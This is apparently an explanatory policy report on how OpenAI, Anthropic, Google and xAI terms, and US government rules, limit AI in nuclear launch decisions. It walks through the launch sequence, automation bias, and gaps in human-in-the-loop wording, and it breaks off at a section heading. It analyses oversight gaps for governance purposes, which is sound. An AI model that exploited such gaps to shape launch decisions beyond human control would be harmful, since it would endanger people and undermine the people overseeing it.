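# Voluntary limits by frontier AI companies on AI in nuclear launch decisions

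## How a nuclear launch is ordered and where AI could enter

Frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell these models to businesses, the public and armed forces, including those of the United States, which has nuclear weapons. This raises the question of whether the companies have promised to keep their models out of nuclear launch decisions, and whether they should. Such a promise would be voluntary, because no law requires it. Governments have also made pledges, mostly to keep a human in charge of the decision.

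How much such a promise covers depends on what "the decision to launch" includes, which is not obvious. In the United States, the president alone gives the order, but many other people and machines shape what the president knows at the time.

### The authority and the system that serves it

In the United States, the president alone has the legal power to order the use of nuclear weapons, an arrangement that officials call sole authority. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the policy to a 1948 National Security Council paper. Its usual legal basis is the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The president can ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers have a duty to follow only legal orders, but doubts about an order's legality would more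 likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

Nuclear command and control is the exercise of this authority over the forces. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the wider system that makes it possible, made up of the sensors, networks, people and procedures that carry warnings to leaders and orders to forces. NC3 has grown piecemeal since the 1950s, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the requirement for NC3 as "always/never", meaning that a launch must always be possible when the president orders one and must never happen by accident or without that order.

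A state can therefore keep launch authority entirely with humans and still use AI throughout NC3. Much of the disagreement about company limits is about whether that combination is acceptable.

### From warning to launch

A large Russian missile attack would give the president the least time to decide whether to fire back before the warheads land. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out the sequence minute by minute.

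The process starts when infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, about a minute after a missile launch, and send the data to warning teams at several sites. One team is at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and another is at Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces. By minute four, these two teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America.

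*Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Pentagon's handbook, describes the assessment of an attack on North America as a combination of sensor information and the NORAD commander's judgement of whether that information is valid. The Pentagon also wants two independent sources that work on different physical principles, normally infrared satellites and radar. The radars detect the missiles only in mid-flight, from about minute ten, so a president in a hurry could give the launch order before the second source has reported.

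If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president between minutes four and nine and bring whichever advisers they can reach into a conference call. Blair thought the notification might begin with an irregular call to the president's mobile phone. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, and Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon planning official, told Knight-Boyle that there is a formal procedure, in which increasingly senior people normally join the call before it reaches the president. In a massive surprise attack, the duty officers would skip most of those steps.

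At about minute nine, the commander of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat, the options and their consequences, then recommends an option. The options come from years of earlier work. A president issues guidance on what nuclear weapons are supposed to achieve, the Pentagon turns it into targets and plans, and lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. The resulting options go into the "black book" that a military aide always carries near the president. One former aide compared the simplified version to a diner's breakfast menu. If nothing in the book fits, Strategic Command can draw up a new option during the crisis. Planners can prepare a strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but a strike with hundreds of weapons for entirely new objectives would take longer than a crisis allows, partly because lawyers still have to review it.

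In Blair's timeline, the president must then decide by about minute 17, roughly seven minutes after the briefing. The Congressional Research Service reports similar estimates of under ten minutes.

The president then authenticates the order by reading a code from a card, the "biscuit", to the Pentagon's command centre. The code proves that the speaker is the president but does not launch any missiles. The centre converts the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and sends it to the crews, who compare its codes with sealed codes in their own safes. By minute 22, crews on land have targeted and unlocked their missiles, and the first ones leave their silos. The incoming warheads begin to land at about minute 27. American submarines start firing about ten minutes later.

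Missiles from submarines near the US coast might arrive in 15 minutes, half the 30 minutes that a missile from Russian territory needs. Blair did not time this case, but in his timeline the president is not fully briefed until minute ten, and crews need about five minutes between the order and the first launch. At that pace, a 15-minute flight would leave the president no time to think.

Other launch decisions may allow more time. A war in Europe might escalate slowly, or an adversary might fire one weapon and stop. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so a president could also consider a strike with no missile in the air. Submarines at sea would probably survive an attack, so a president can wait for it to land before responding. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, writes in *Artificial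 Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders may have days or weeks in such cases.

### Seven tasks for AI

An AI system could do some work at every step of the launch sequence. The tasks below follow the order of that sequence, and each entry ends by stating whether the task informs the launch decision, makes it or carries it out.

1. Detection: picking out missile launches in satellite and radar data. Informs.
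2. Assessment: estimating whether an attack is under way, from sensor data and intelligence. Informs.
3. Briefing: summarising the situation for the president and advisers, or predicting an adversary's next move. Informs.
4. Options: drafting, adapting or ranking strike plans. Informs.
5. Choice: deciding whether to strike, and with which option. Takes the decision.
6. Transmission: authenticating the order and sending it to the crews. Carries it out.
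7. Execution: aiming and releasing the weapons. Carries it out.

Tasks 1 to 4 are decision support, meaning AI that informs a human decision without taking it. AI used for the last two entries could take over part of the decision. Software that only checks the president's code and forwards a message decides nothing, but software that could produce a valid order without a president would in practice have taken over task 5. Execution can also involve decisions. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the US National Security Council, imagines a president who approves one broad option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region strike the targets by themselves. Machines would then have decided much of what happened in a nuclear war that the president started. Vaddi says no US nuclear delivery system can do this today and places the idea some 30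 years away.

Former officials disagree about how much AI should be used in the first four tasks. In the same ChinaTalk conversation, Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong. He thinks AI will greatly improve early warning and detection, and that only the decision to use the weapons has to stay with the president. Vaddi makes an argument that is serious given the seven minutes in Blair's timeline: if a model merges intelligence faster than a staff can, the president has longer to think and may feel less pressure to fire before the attack lands.

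Shanahan accepts that AI can help with warning, but worries more about the supporting tasks than about the launch order itself. Automating the order is a well-understood danger and relatively easy to forbid. Errors further down are harder to see, because one model's mistake can become the next one's input. He also points outside NC3 altogether. Staff who use a commercial language model for intelligence analysis or mission planning may produce an assessment that later feeds into a nuclear briefing, and nobody in the room may know that a model had a hand in it. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3, but thought its arrival in neighbouring systems all but certain. (The head of Strategic Command had already told Congress that year that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions.)

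This indirect route is probably the one that concerns AI companies most. A general-purpose model is well suited to summarising reports and drafting plans, but would be an odd choice for reading infrared satellite data. It would be used most in the slow crisis, when staff have days to generate assessments and options, though they also have days to check them.

### What the person in the loop adds

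The usual answer to these worries is to require a human in the loop, meaning that a person must make or approve the decision before the system acts. A weaker version, the human on the loop, lets the system act while a person watches and can step in. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds broad agreement among states that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions, but little clarity about what that control means or which actions it covers. If the human-in-the-loop rule applies only to task 5, a president can satisfy it by approving a strike drafted by AI, relying on an AI assessment of radar data that was also interpreted by AI.

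Whether such a president has really decided anything depends on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output over their own judgement or other evidence. Su and colleagues fear that operators will, over time, mistake a system's suggestions for their own independent thinking. Shanahan expects the tendency to be strongest under time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress, all of which a president would face in minutes ten to 17. Researchers have begun to test AI advice in simulated nuclear crises. A person with a few seconds and no other source of information provides little check on a machine, even in conventional war. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, points out that the US Patriot air defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though it had human operators in the loop.

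A person with some independent knowledge can catch a warning system's error. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, doubted the report because an American first strike with only five missiles made no sense to him, and he knew that the system was new and barely tested. He judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. The system had in fact mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. His superiors reprimanded him for breaking protocol.

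Messmer writes that Petrov saved the world from an inadvertent nuclear escalation, which may slightly overstate his role, since any attack he reported would have gone to superiors who could have doubted it themselves. Petrov considered two things that the warning data did not contain, what a real attack would look like and how far to trust the instrument. A modern AI system might conceivably weigh such things too, but it would have very little to learn from because there have been so few nuclear crises.

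Petrov also had no power to order a launch. He worked at the assessment stage, task 2 on the list, several levels below anyone who did. A rule that required a human only for the final launch decision would have allowed the Soviet Union to replace him with software.

The Soviet Union also built the system that came closest to giving a machine a part in the launch decision. Vaddi cites this system, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand", as proof that the problem is older than modern AI. It was meant to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership. Nobody outside Russia can confirm the details, and public accounts rely heavily on former Soviet officers, but the outline is fairly consistent. Leaders would switch the system on during a crisis. Sensors would then check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the system would test whether its links to the high command still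 worked. If it detected explosions and the links were down, it would pass launch authority to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could then fire command rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they flew over the country.

Perimeter was new because it transferred authority under conditions that a machine checked. Its use of rockets was not new, since the United States also had a rocket for broadcasting launch codes, which Cortino and Murphy date to 1961. In most accounts officers still made the final choice, so even Perimeter appears not to have handed task 5 to a machine. However, those officers would have known almost nothing beyond the information the system gave them.

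### What a company's limit can look like

A red line is a use that a company or state says it will not permit under any circumstances. McGuire describes Anthropic's position on fully autonomous weapons as a claim that the technology is not ready yet. If he is right, that position is not a red line, because better technology would remove the limit. For nuclear launch, a company also has to specify which tasks its red line covers. If it refuses only to let its model choose whether to strike, the refusal does not cover ranking the options.

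A company has four ways to write down its limit or build it in. The most visible is a usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do with its models. It applies to customers in general, but the company can change it at any time and agree to exceptions. A contract term binds one customer, such as the Pentagon, and gives the company a legal claim if the customer breaks it, but the public may never see the wording.

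The company can train the model to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (smaller programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs) and monitor use for signs of trouble. These technical safeguards, together called the company's safety stack, do not rely on the customer's good faith, but the company must be able to keep them running wherever the customer uses the model.

A safety framework is a published policy that sets out the safeguards a company will apply when a model has certain dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. It usually contains little about how a legitimate government customer uses the model. A company could therefore follow its framework fully while a military staff used the model to rank nuclear strike options.

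## What AI companies have promised and whether it covers nuclear launch

As of late November 2026, no frontier AI company is known to have made a public promise that names nuclear launch. The evidence is best for OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish their usage policies and have described their military red lines at length. Only a few clauses of Google's Pentagon contract are public, through press reports, and even less is public about xAI's. For Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers, no such promise has come to light, but their policies could still contain one.

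OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all made broader promises, such as those about autonomous weapons, that might cover a nuclear launch decision without mentioning it. Whether they do depends on the exact wording and on whether the promise is still in force, because companies have withdrawn earlier promises about military use.

### OpenAI and high-stakes decisions

OpenAI has come closest to a promise about launch. On 28 February 2026, a day after agreeing to supply models for the classified networks of the Pentagon (which the government now calls the Department of War), the company listed three red lines in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). They rule out using OpenAI technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems, and for "high-stakes automated decisions". The third seems to cover nuclear launch, since no decision has higher stakes. But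 OpenAI's only example is a "social credit" system, in which a state scores its citizens, and the announcement never mentions nuclear weapons.

The contract is narrower than the red line. The few paragraphs OpenAI quoted from it begin by allowing the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes". This term, which the Pentagon sought from every supplier, leaves the limits on use to law and government policy. Under the two restrictions that follow, the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and it may not "assume other high-stakes decisions" for which those rules require a human's approval.

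To assume a decision means to take it over. A model that only gives advice does not take over the decision, however persuasive the advice, so the clause does not restrict decision support, which includes tasks 1 to 4 of the launch sequence (detection, assessment, briefing and options).

The clause also applies only where a law, regulation or department policy already requires a human to approve the decision. OpenAI adds no requirement of its own, but it gains the right to end the contract if the Pentagon breaks one of these existing rules. That right has some value, but much less than a flat refusal would. The president's sole authority over nuclear launch is arguably such a rule, and the US government has also made more explicit pledges to keep a human in charge. While these remain in place, the clause very probably bars a model from making the launch decision. If a future government dropped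 them, the clause might no longer apply to launch.

OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and autonomous weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen those two red lines. It makes no such claim about its third red line, on other high-stakes decisions, and the published wording on that subject includes no date.

The rest of the contract could change this reading in either direction. The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had released only snippets, so outsiders could not verify its claims. Criticism led to one revision, which OpenAI published on 2 March. The new language addresses domestic surveillance and specifically covers personal data bought from commercial sources. OpenAI also reported the Pentagon's assurance that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The Pentagon was evidently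 willing to accept more specific wording within days, at least on a subject where it claimed to agree already. OpenAI announced no similar addition about nuclear weapons.

### OpenAI's later principles

In July 2026 OpenAI published a longer set of principles for its national security work. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applies them to existing work with the Pentagon and to future contracts. The principles do not mention nuclear weapons either, but they explain what the company means by a high-stakes decision and by human judgement.

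In the principles, OpenAI describes high-stakes decisions as those that directly affect an identifiable person's rights, liberty or safety, such as an arrest or the denial of an essential service. This description fits a nuclear strike poorly, because whoever orders the strike doesn't know who most of the victims would be. A separate entry on the use of force fits much better. In it, OpenAI refuses to support systems that "remove or limit users' ability to exercise appropriate human judgment" over force.

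People may exercise appropriate judgement without deciding on every action. They may set the type of target, the area and the duration in advance and let the system act within those bounds. This standard would not clearly exclude the case Vaddi imagines, in which a president approves one broad nuclear option and autonomous weapons pick the targets. OpenAI does not categorically rule out targeting work, but it promises "heightened scrutiny" for systems that automate substantial parts of targeting.

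However, the principles go well beyond the contract clause in addressing automation bias. They require human judgement to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and OpenAI acknowledges that reviewers may defer to a system's outputs or lack the capacity to assess them. When that risk is significant, OpenAI promises to explain it to the customer and to design tools that make review and intervention feasible. A president with seven minutes to decide is an obvious example of such a reviewer, so OpenAI could reasonably conclude from its principles that it should refuse to support an AI adviser for that situation or insist on redesigning it.

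The company has not publicly drawn that conclusion. It will apply the principles case by case and build what it calls "case law", which it promises to share internally, subject to legal and security obligations. Outsiders may never learn how it ruled on a nuclear case. Publishing a principle in July also does not change a contract signed in February, unless the contract allows for that.

The rules for ordinary customers are stricter on weapons. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "weapons development, procurement, or use", including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous version (2025) had the same line. The current policy also forbids automating high-stakes actions in national security without human review. OpenAI (2026) described this review requirement as a long-standing rule in a June reply to Amnesty International.

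Taken literally, the ban on weapons use would keep OpenAI's models out of nuclear strike planning. But the company can grant approved partners exceptions to the policy, and it gives national security as an example. Those partners must still preserve human judgement over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force. The Pentagon may therefore be exempt from the ban on weapons use but not from the requirement for human judgement.

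### Anthropic's two exclusions

Anthropic stated its red lines during a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive rejected two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Only the second exception could affect nuclear launch. Amodei defined such weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets".

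Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He considers mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He said fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's models are too unreliable to run them and proper oversight does not yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company was "not categorically against" such weapons. McGuire was therefore right that this limit depends on the state of the technology, and it is not strictly a red line.

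The definition does not cover most of NC3. A president orders the strike and crews carry it out, so humans would still be in the loop even if Claude assessed the warning, wrote the briefing and ranked the options. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, simulation and operational planning among the military uses that Anthropic already supported. He did not say whether any of that work was nuclear, but neither of his exclusions would bar nuclear work of these kinds.

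Anthropic's red line on fully autonomous weapons would not cover a system in which a model decides whether to launch a nuclear strike and human crews carry out the order. The model would have made the decision meant to be reserved for a human, but the missile would not be a fully autonomous weapon under Amodei's definition because the crews would still be in the loop. No government is known to want such a system, and Anthropic would very probably object to one, but it would have to do so on other grounds.

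### The exception for missile defence

Anthropic was willing to relax its limit on autonomous weapons for missile defence. The question came up in December 2025, according to *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, asked Amodei whether, because of this limit, Anthropic would refuse to let its models stop hypersonic missiles flying towards the United States, if they could.

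People familiar with the administration claimed that Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said every version of the company's proposed contract would have let its models support missile defence "and similar uses". At a February meeting, Amodei again told the Pentagon that it could use Claude to automate missile defence.

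There is a good argument for the exception. An interceptor aims at a missile rather than a city, and a human may not have time to approve each shot. A false alarm would usually waste some interceptors, whereas a false alarm that led to a nuclear launch could start a war. (Mistakes can still kill people, as the Patriot incidents of 2003 showed.)

Missile defence and nuclear warning use much of the same information. To fire at the right objects, a missile defence system has to determine whether an attack is under way and what is coming, which is close to task 2. If its assessment also goes to the president's advisers, a model that Anthropic permitted for defence becomes part of the launch decision. A human on that conference call might also find it hard to doubt the warning once interceptors have been launched.

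"Similar uses" has no public definition either. It may cover only shooting down drones and artillery shells, but it could also cover destroying enemy missiles before launch, which US planners have long discussed as a complement to interceptors. Against a nuclear state, that would mean attacking its nuclear forces. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant this, but because the phrase doesn't rule it out, a contract would need to exclude it explicitly.

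### Anthropic's rules for everyone else

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has some of the broadest language about nuclear weapons. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. The policy forbids customers to design, produce, "operate, test, deploy, or plan the deployment of" nuclear weapons. A separate item forbids developing or operating software for targeting, fire control or engagement.

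Anthropic's public rule on nuclear weapons now covers using them as well as making them, but this change is recent. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) preserves the wording from April, when the nuclear item covered only synthesising or otherwise developing such weapons. The rule was therefore mainly about making them during the dispute with the Pentagon.

A customer who asked Claude to draft a nuclear strike plan would probably break the new rule, because the rule's word "operate" seems broad enough to cover firing a weapon. There is some room for argument over "deployed", because nuclear planners use it for a weapon that is in place and ready and call firing it "employment". Anthropic's examples of weapons-critical technology are fissile material production, enrichment and device design, which are all steps in building a bomb. They suggest that the drafters were thinking mainly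 of people who do not yet have one.

The policy may also fail to bind government customers that have nuclear weapons. Anthropic reserves the right to agree to different restrictions with them if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) allows selected agencies to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis but keeps the ban on the "design or use of weapons". In a post on government access, Anthropic says this analysis includes advance warning of possible military activity. Such warnings could help a government assess a nuclear attack, particularly in a slow crisis.

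The Pentagon contracts presumably allowed more than these published exceptions do. Amodei's list of military uses includes operational planning and cyber operations, which go beyond foreign intelligence analysis, and he named only two exclusions from the contracts. Whether the contracts kept any ban on nuclear use is not public.

### Google's contract and xAI's

The reported terms of Google's contract are weaker than OpenAI's. In April 2026 Google confirmed a deal that lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", The Next Web reported. The parties agree that Gemini is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and "should not be used" for either without appropriate human oversight and control. Contracts normally use "shall" or "will" for obligations, so a court might read "should" as a shared expectation instead.

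Other clauses make it harder for Google to enforce even that. The company has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, citing The Information. The Jerusalem Post also reported that Google must help adjust the model's safety settings and filters when the government asks. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the restrictions "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

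Google's wording is more specific than OpenAI's published clause in mentioning target selection, a large part of drafting a nuclear strike option. But it allows target selection under appropriate human oversight, and planners who check the model's list of targets could plausibly claim to provide that. Google's reported clauses contain no equivalent of OpenAI's line on other high-stakes decisions.

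Google's public rules do not clearly cover nuclear launch decisions. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bans automated decisions made without human supervision in "high-risk domains" if they materially harm individual rights. The policy's examples of these domains include employment, healthcare, finance and housing, but not defence.

A company can also limit its military work by declining particular projects. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Declining works when the company would have to build the product, but it is less effective for a general-purpose model already on a classified network, because military staff can put the model to new uses without asking Google to build anything.

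The same report counts Elon Musk's xAI among the companies that have given the Pentagon broad classified access, but does not give the wording of xAI's terms. Toropin and O'Brien (2026), in *Dario Amodei says he 'cannot in good conscience' bow to Pentagon's demands*, report that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied any interest in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". His statement describes the Pentagon's intentions in February 2026, but it does not commit xAI to anything or cover AI that advises a human.

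### What "nuclear" means in a safety framework

When companies mention nuclear weapons in their safety documents, they usually mean the danger that a model could help someone build a weapon they otherwise couldn't. These mentions can give the impression that the companies have also dealt with launch decisions.

The two dangers require different safeguards. Someone who wants to build a nuclear weapon needs a design, engineering skill and, above all, highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A company can make this harder by withholding technical knowledge, so it tests how much of that knowledge its model can provide and blocks dangerous answers. Blocking those answers doesn't reduce the risk that a state that already has nuclear weapons and the legal power to use them will launch because of a false warning, a bad assessment or advice it had no time to question.

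The danger of a mistaken launch does not necessarily grow with a model's abilities, although safety frameworks generally assume that danger does. A weak model that misreads a radar report could do as much damage as a strong one if staff trust it equally. A better model might make fewer errors but earn more trust, which could make the remaining errors harder to catch.

Even the danger of building nuclear weapons is not prominent in every framework. Anthropic reports that the thresholds in its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, cover chemical and biological weapons production and several risks from AI itself. It assesses nuclear threats under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes the same emphasis elsewhere in the industry, where several companies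 have recently added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear warheads, is also about misuse of knowledge. The two built a classifier to separate dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones on topics such as nuclear power. A request to compare three radar tracks and estimate the chance of an attack would contain no weapon secrets, so it would fall outside what such a classifier is meant to catch.

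The companies' work with the US national laboratories can cause similar confusion. OpenAI describes a bioscience research partnership with Los Alamos, which also designs nuclear weapons, and Amodei claims that Anthropic was the first frontier company to deploy models at the laboratories. Neither shows that a model has any part in launch decisions, because the laboratories look after warheads but do not decide whether to use them.

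### Applying the wording to the launch sequence

In a hypothetical four-day crisis, analysts ask a model to combine satellite images with intercepted messages, and it estimates an 80 per cent chance that an adversary is preparing a nuclear strike. Planners then ask it for limited options, and it drafts three and recommends the second. The president reads a summary, asks a few questions and orders the second option.

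Neither OpenAI's contract clause nor Anthropic's red lines would forbid any of this. The model did not assume the decision, because the president made it, and no weapon selected and engaged targets without a human. If the 80 per cent estimate was badly wrong, the president may have started a nuclear war on a model's advice even though the Pentagon kept to every published term.

The table shows how the wording applies to all seven tasks and to missile defence. The last column covers a customer without a special contract with Anthropic. None of the companies has published answers, so the entries are interpretations.

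| Task | OpenAI's contract clause, February 2026 | Anthropic's two red lines, February 2026 | Anthropic's public policy, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear: detecting a missile is not plainly operating a weapon |
| 2. Warning assessment | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear, for the same reason |
| 3. Briefing | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear: depends on whether it helps to plan a strike |
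| 4. Drafting options | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| 5. Choosing to strike | Barred while law or Pentagon policy requires human approval | Unclear: barred if no human takes part afterwards | Barred |
| 6. Sending the order | Allowed if a human gave the order; otherwise as for task 5 | Allowed if a human gave the order; otherwise as for task 5 | Probably barred as operating a weapon |
| 7. Execution | Barred if the model directs autonomous weapons on its own where the rules require human control | Barred if no human is in the loop | Barred |
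| Missile defence | Allowed with human control; without it, depends on law and Pentagon policy | Allowed by the stated exception | Barred without a special contract |

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". Its clause is clearer than Anthropic's red lines on the choice to strike, because it covers decisions as well as weapons. Anthropic's limit is stronger on carrying out a strike, because it applies whatever the law permits, while OpenAI's depends on what the law and the Pentagon require.

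OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards, including classifiers and cloud-only deployment. Cloud-only deployment means that its models run in data centres and not on weapons, which the company argues prevents them from powering fully autonomous weapons. This argument does not apply to nuclear launch, because a model in a data centre could still assess a warning or recommend a strike.

Companies may not need to name nuclear launch for their promises to cover task 5, because a court or a Pentagon lawyer would probably count it as a high-stakes decision. A general promise about human decisions is much less help with tasks 2 to 4. Former officials such as McGuire, Vaddi and Shanahan disagree about how far to use AI in those tasks, and the Pentagon cannot tell from a general promise which of them the company agrees with.

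## What governments have promised and enacted on AI and nuclear launch

The scope of OpenAI's contract clause on high-stakes decisions depends on which government rules already require human approval, and the United States has fewer of these rules than when OpenAI signed. The clearest American ban was in a White House framework of October 2024, which President Trump rescinded in June 2026. An act of Congress from December 2024 is still in force, but it states a policy and prohibits nothing outright. A Senate committee has proposed a ban in a defence bill that had not passed by mid-November 2026. The international texts are political statements that no court can enforce.

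### The 2022 formula and the 2024 ban

The Biden administration promised in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Several American and allied texts use the same or similar wording.

The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the president's own choice. An officer who judges whether a warning is real informs the decision, and the crews who launch the missiles execute it, so a human has to take part at both stages. A government that kept this promise could not have replaced Petrov with software, but it could have given him an AI adviser, because the promise only requires that a human take part. The word "critical" also leaves the Pentagon to judge which actions the promise covers, and these might not include a model writing an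 intelligence summary two days before the president's briefing.

A posture review has little legal force. Congress requires the Pentagon to produce one, but the administration decides its contents. The Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2023) describes the 2022 review as the Biden administration's plans and notes that it superseded the 2018 guidance. A later administration can replace it, and nobody can sue to make the Pentagon follow it.

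The Biden administration turned the promise into a rule in October 2024, when the president signed a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25, and a committee of the National Security Council issued a framework to go with it. Arms Control Today's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* describes the framework's three regulated categories of AI use: prohibited, high-impact, and those affecting federal personnel. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* framework prohibited, among other uses, removing a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. Because agencies had to obey it, this was the strongest American rule on the subject so far, although a president could withdraw it without Congress.

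A less well-known item on the same list arguably did more about decision support. It barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis "based solely on AI outputs" without warning readers. Such a label would have helped somewhat with the indirect route that worries Shanahan, but an analyst who added a few paragraphs could claim that the report no longer rested solely on AI.

### What the June 2026 memorandum removed

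On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The framework was part of that guidance, so the memorandum also rescinded the nuclear ban and the labelling rule. Its public text does not mention nuclear weapons.

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum as part of a turn towards caution because it orders testing of military AI and bars its use for unlawful surveillance. That is a fair reading of those provisions, but the public text is less cautious on nuclear launch, where it withdrew an explicit ban without a visible replacement.

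This does not mean that the United States now permits a machine to order a launch, because the president still has sole authority to order one. The White House also requires AI systems to comply with law and government policy, and commits itself to "safeguarding the constitutional chain of command". It defines a chain of command as a succession of individuals, so a lawyer could argue that a model cannot be part of one. But the definition was probably not written with nuclear weapons in mind, and it is a weak basis for a rule about them.

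A replacement may also exist out of public view. The memorandum called for a classified annex and a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, both due within 90 days, by early September. Either could contain a nuclear rule. If only the annex does, officials with access would have to follow the rule, but the public could not confirm that it existed, and a company might have to sell its model without knowing whether it did.

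The same memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no commercial entity can prevent the use of an AI system that military missions depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to limited waivers. A company that tried to enforce its own nuclear limit after the government had withdrawn the explicit one would therefore risk its contract.

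### The provision that Congress enacted

Congress addressed AI in nuclear launch decisions in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2025, part of the annual series of laws that set defence policy. Section 1638 declares it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and it names three of them: how weapons systems function, how crews validate communications from command authorities, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons.

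The statute protects human control most strongly at the end of the launch sequence. Validation belongs to task 6 (transmission), and "positive human actions in execution" means that people have to do something to carry out an order. The choice itself appears only as a decision "by the President", so the wording assumes a human decision but does not separately protect it. Congress left out the word "informing", so the statute does not require a human in detection or assessment. Congress also did not try to keep AI out of nuclear work generally. In section 1638, it favours using AI to model how warheads function as part of maintaining the stockpile, provided that the Pentagon takes particular care.

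The section has modest legal force. Its heading uses the term "sense of Congress", which normally means an opinion, although the sentence about safeguards is formally a statement of policy. The section uses "should" rather than "shall", and it sets no penalty or reporting duty. A court or a government lawyer might use it to interpret another rule, but it would be hard to enforce on its own. Its main advantage over the framework is that a president cannot repeal it with a memorandum.

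Supporters have described the provision more generously. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, calls it the country's first policy on AI in NC3 and credits it with keeping final authorization firmly under human control. The posture review had set such a policy two years earlier, so "first statute" would be more accurate. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* says the section directs that nuclear weapons must remain under "meaningful human control", but the policy sentence it then quotes contains neither that phrase nor "must". Encode correctly says that the policy leaves room for AI in early warning and strategic communications.

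Section 1638 still gives OpenAI's clause a basis in law, because it remains in force and comes close to requiring human approval for a nuclear strike. When OpenAI signed in February 2026, the framework's much clearer ban could also have provided a basis.

### Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's assurances

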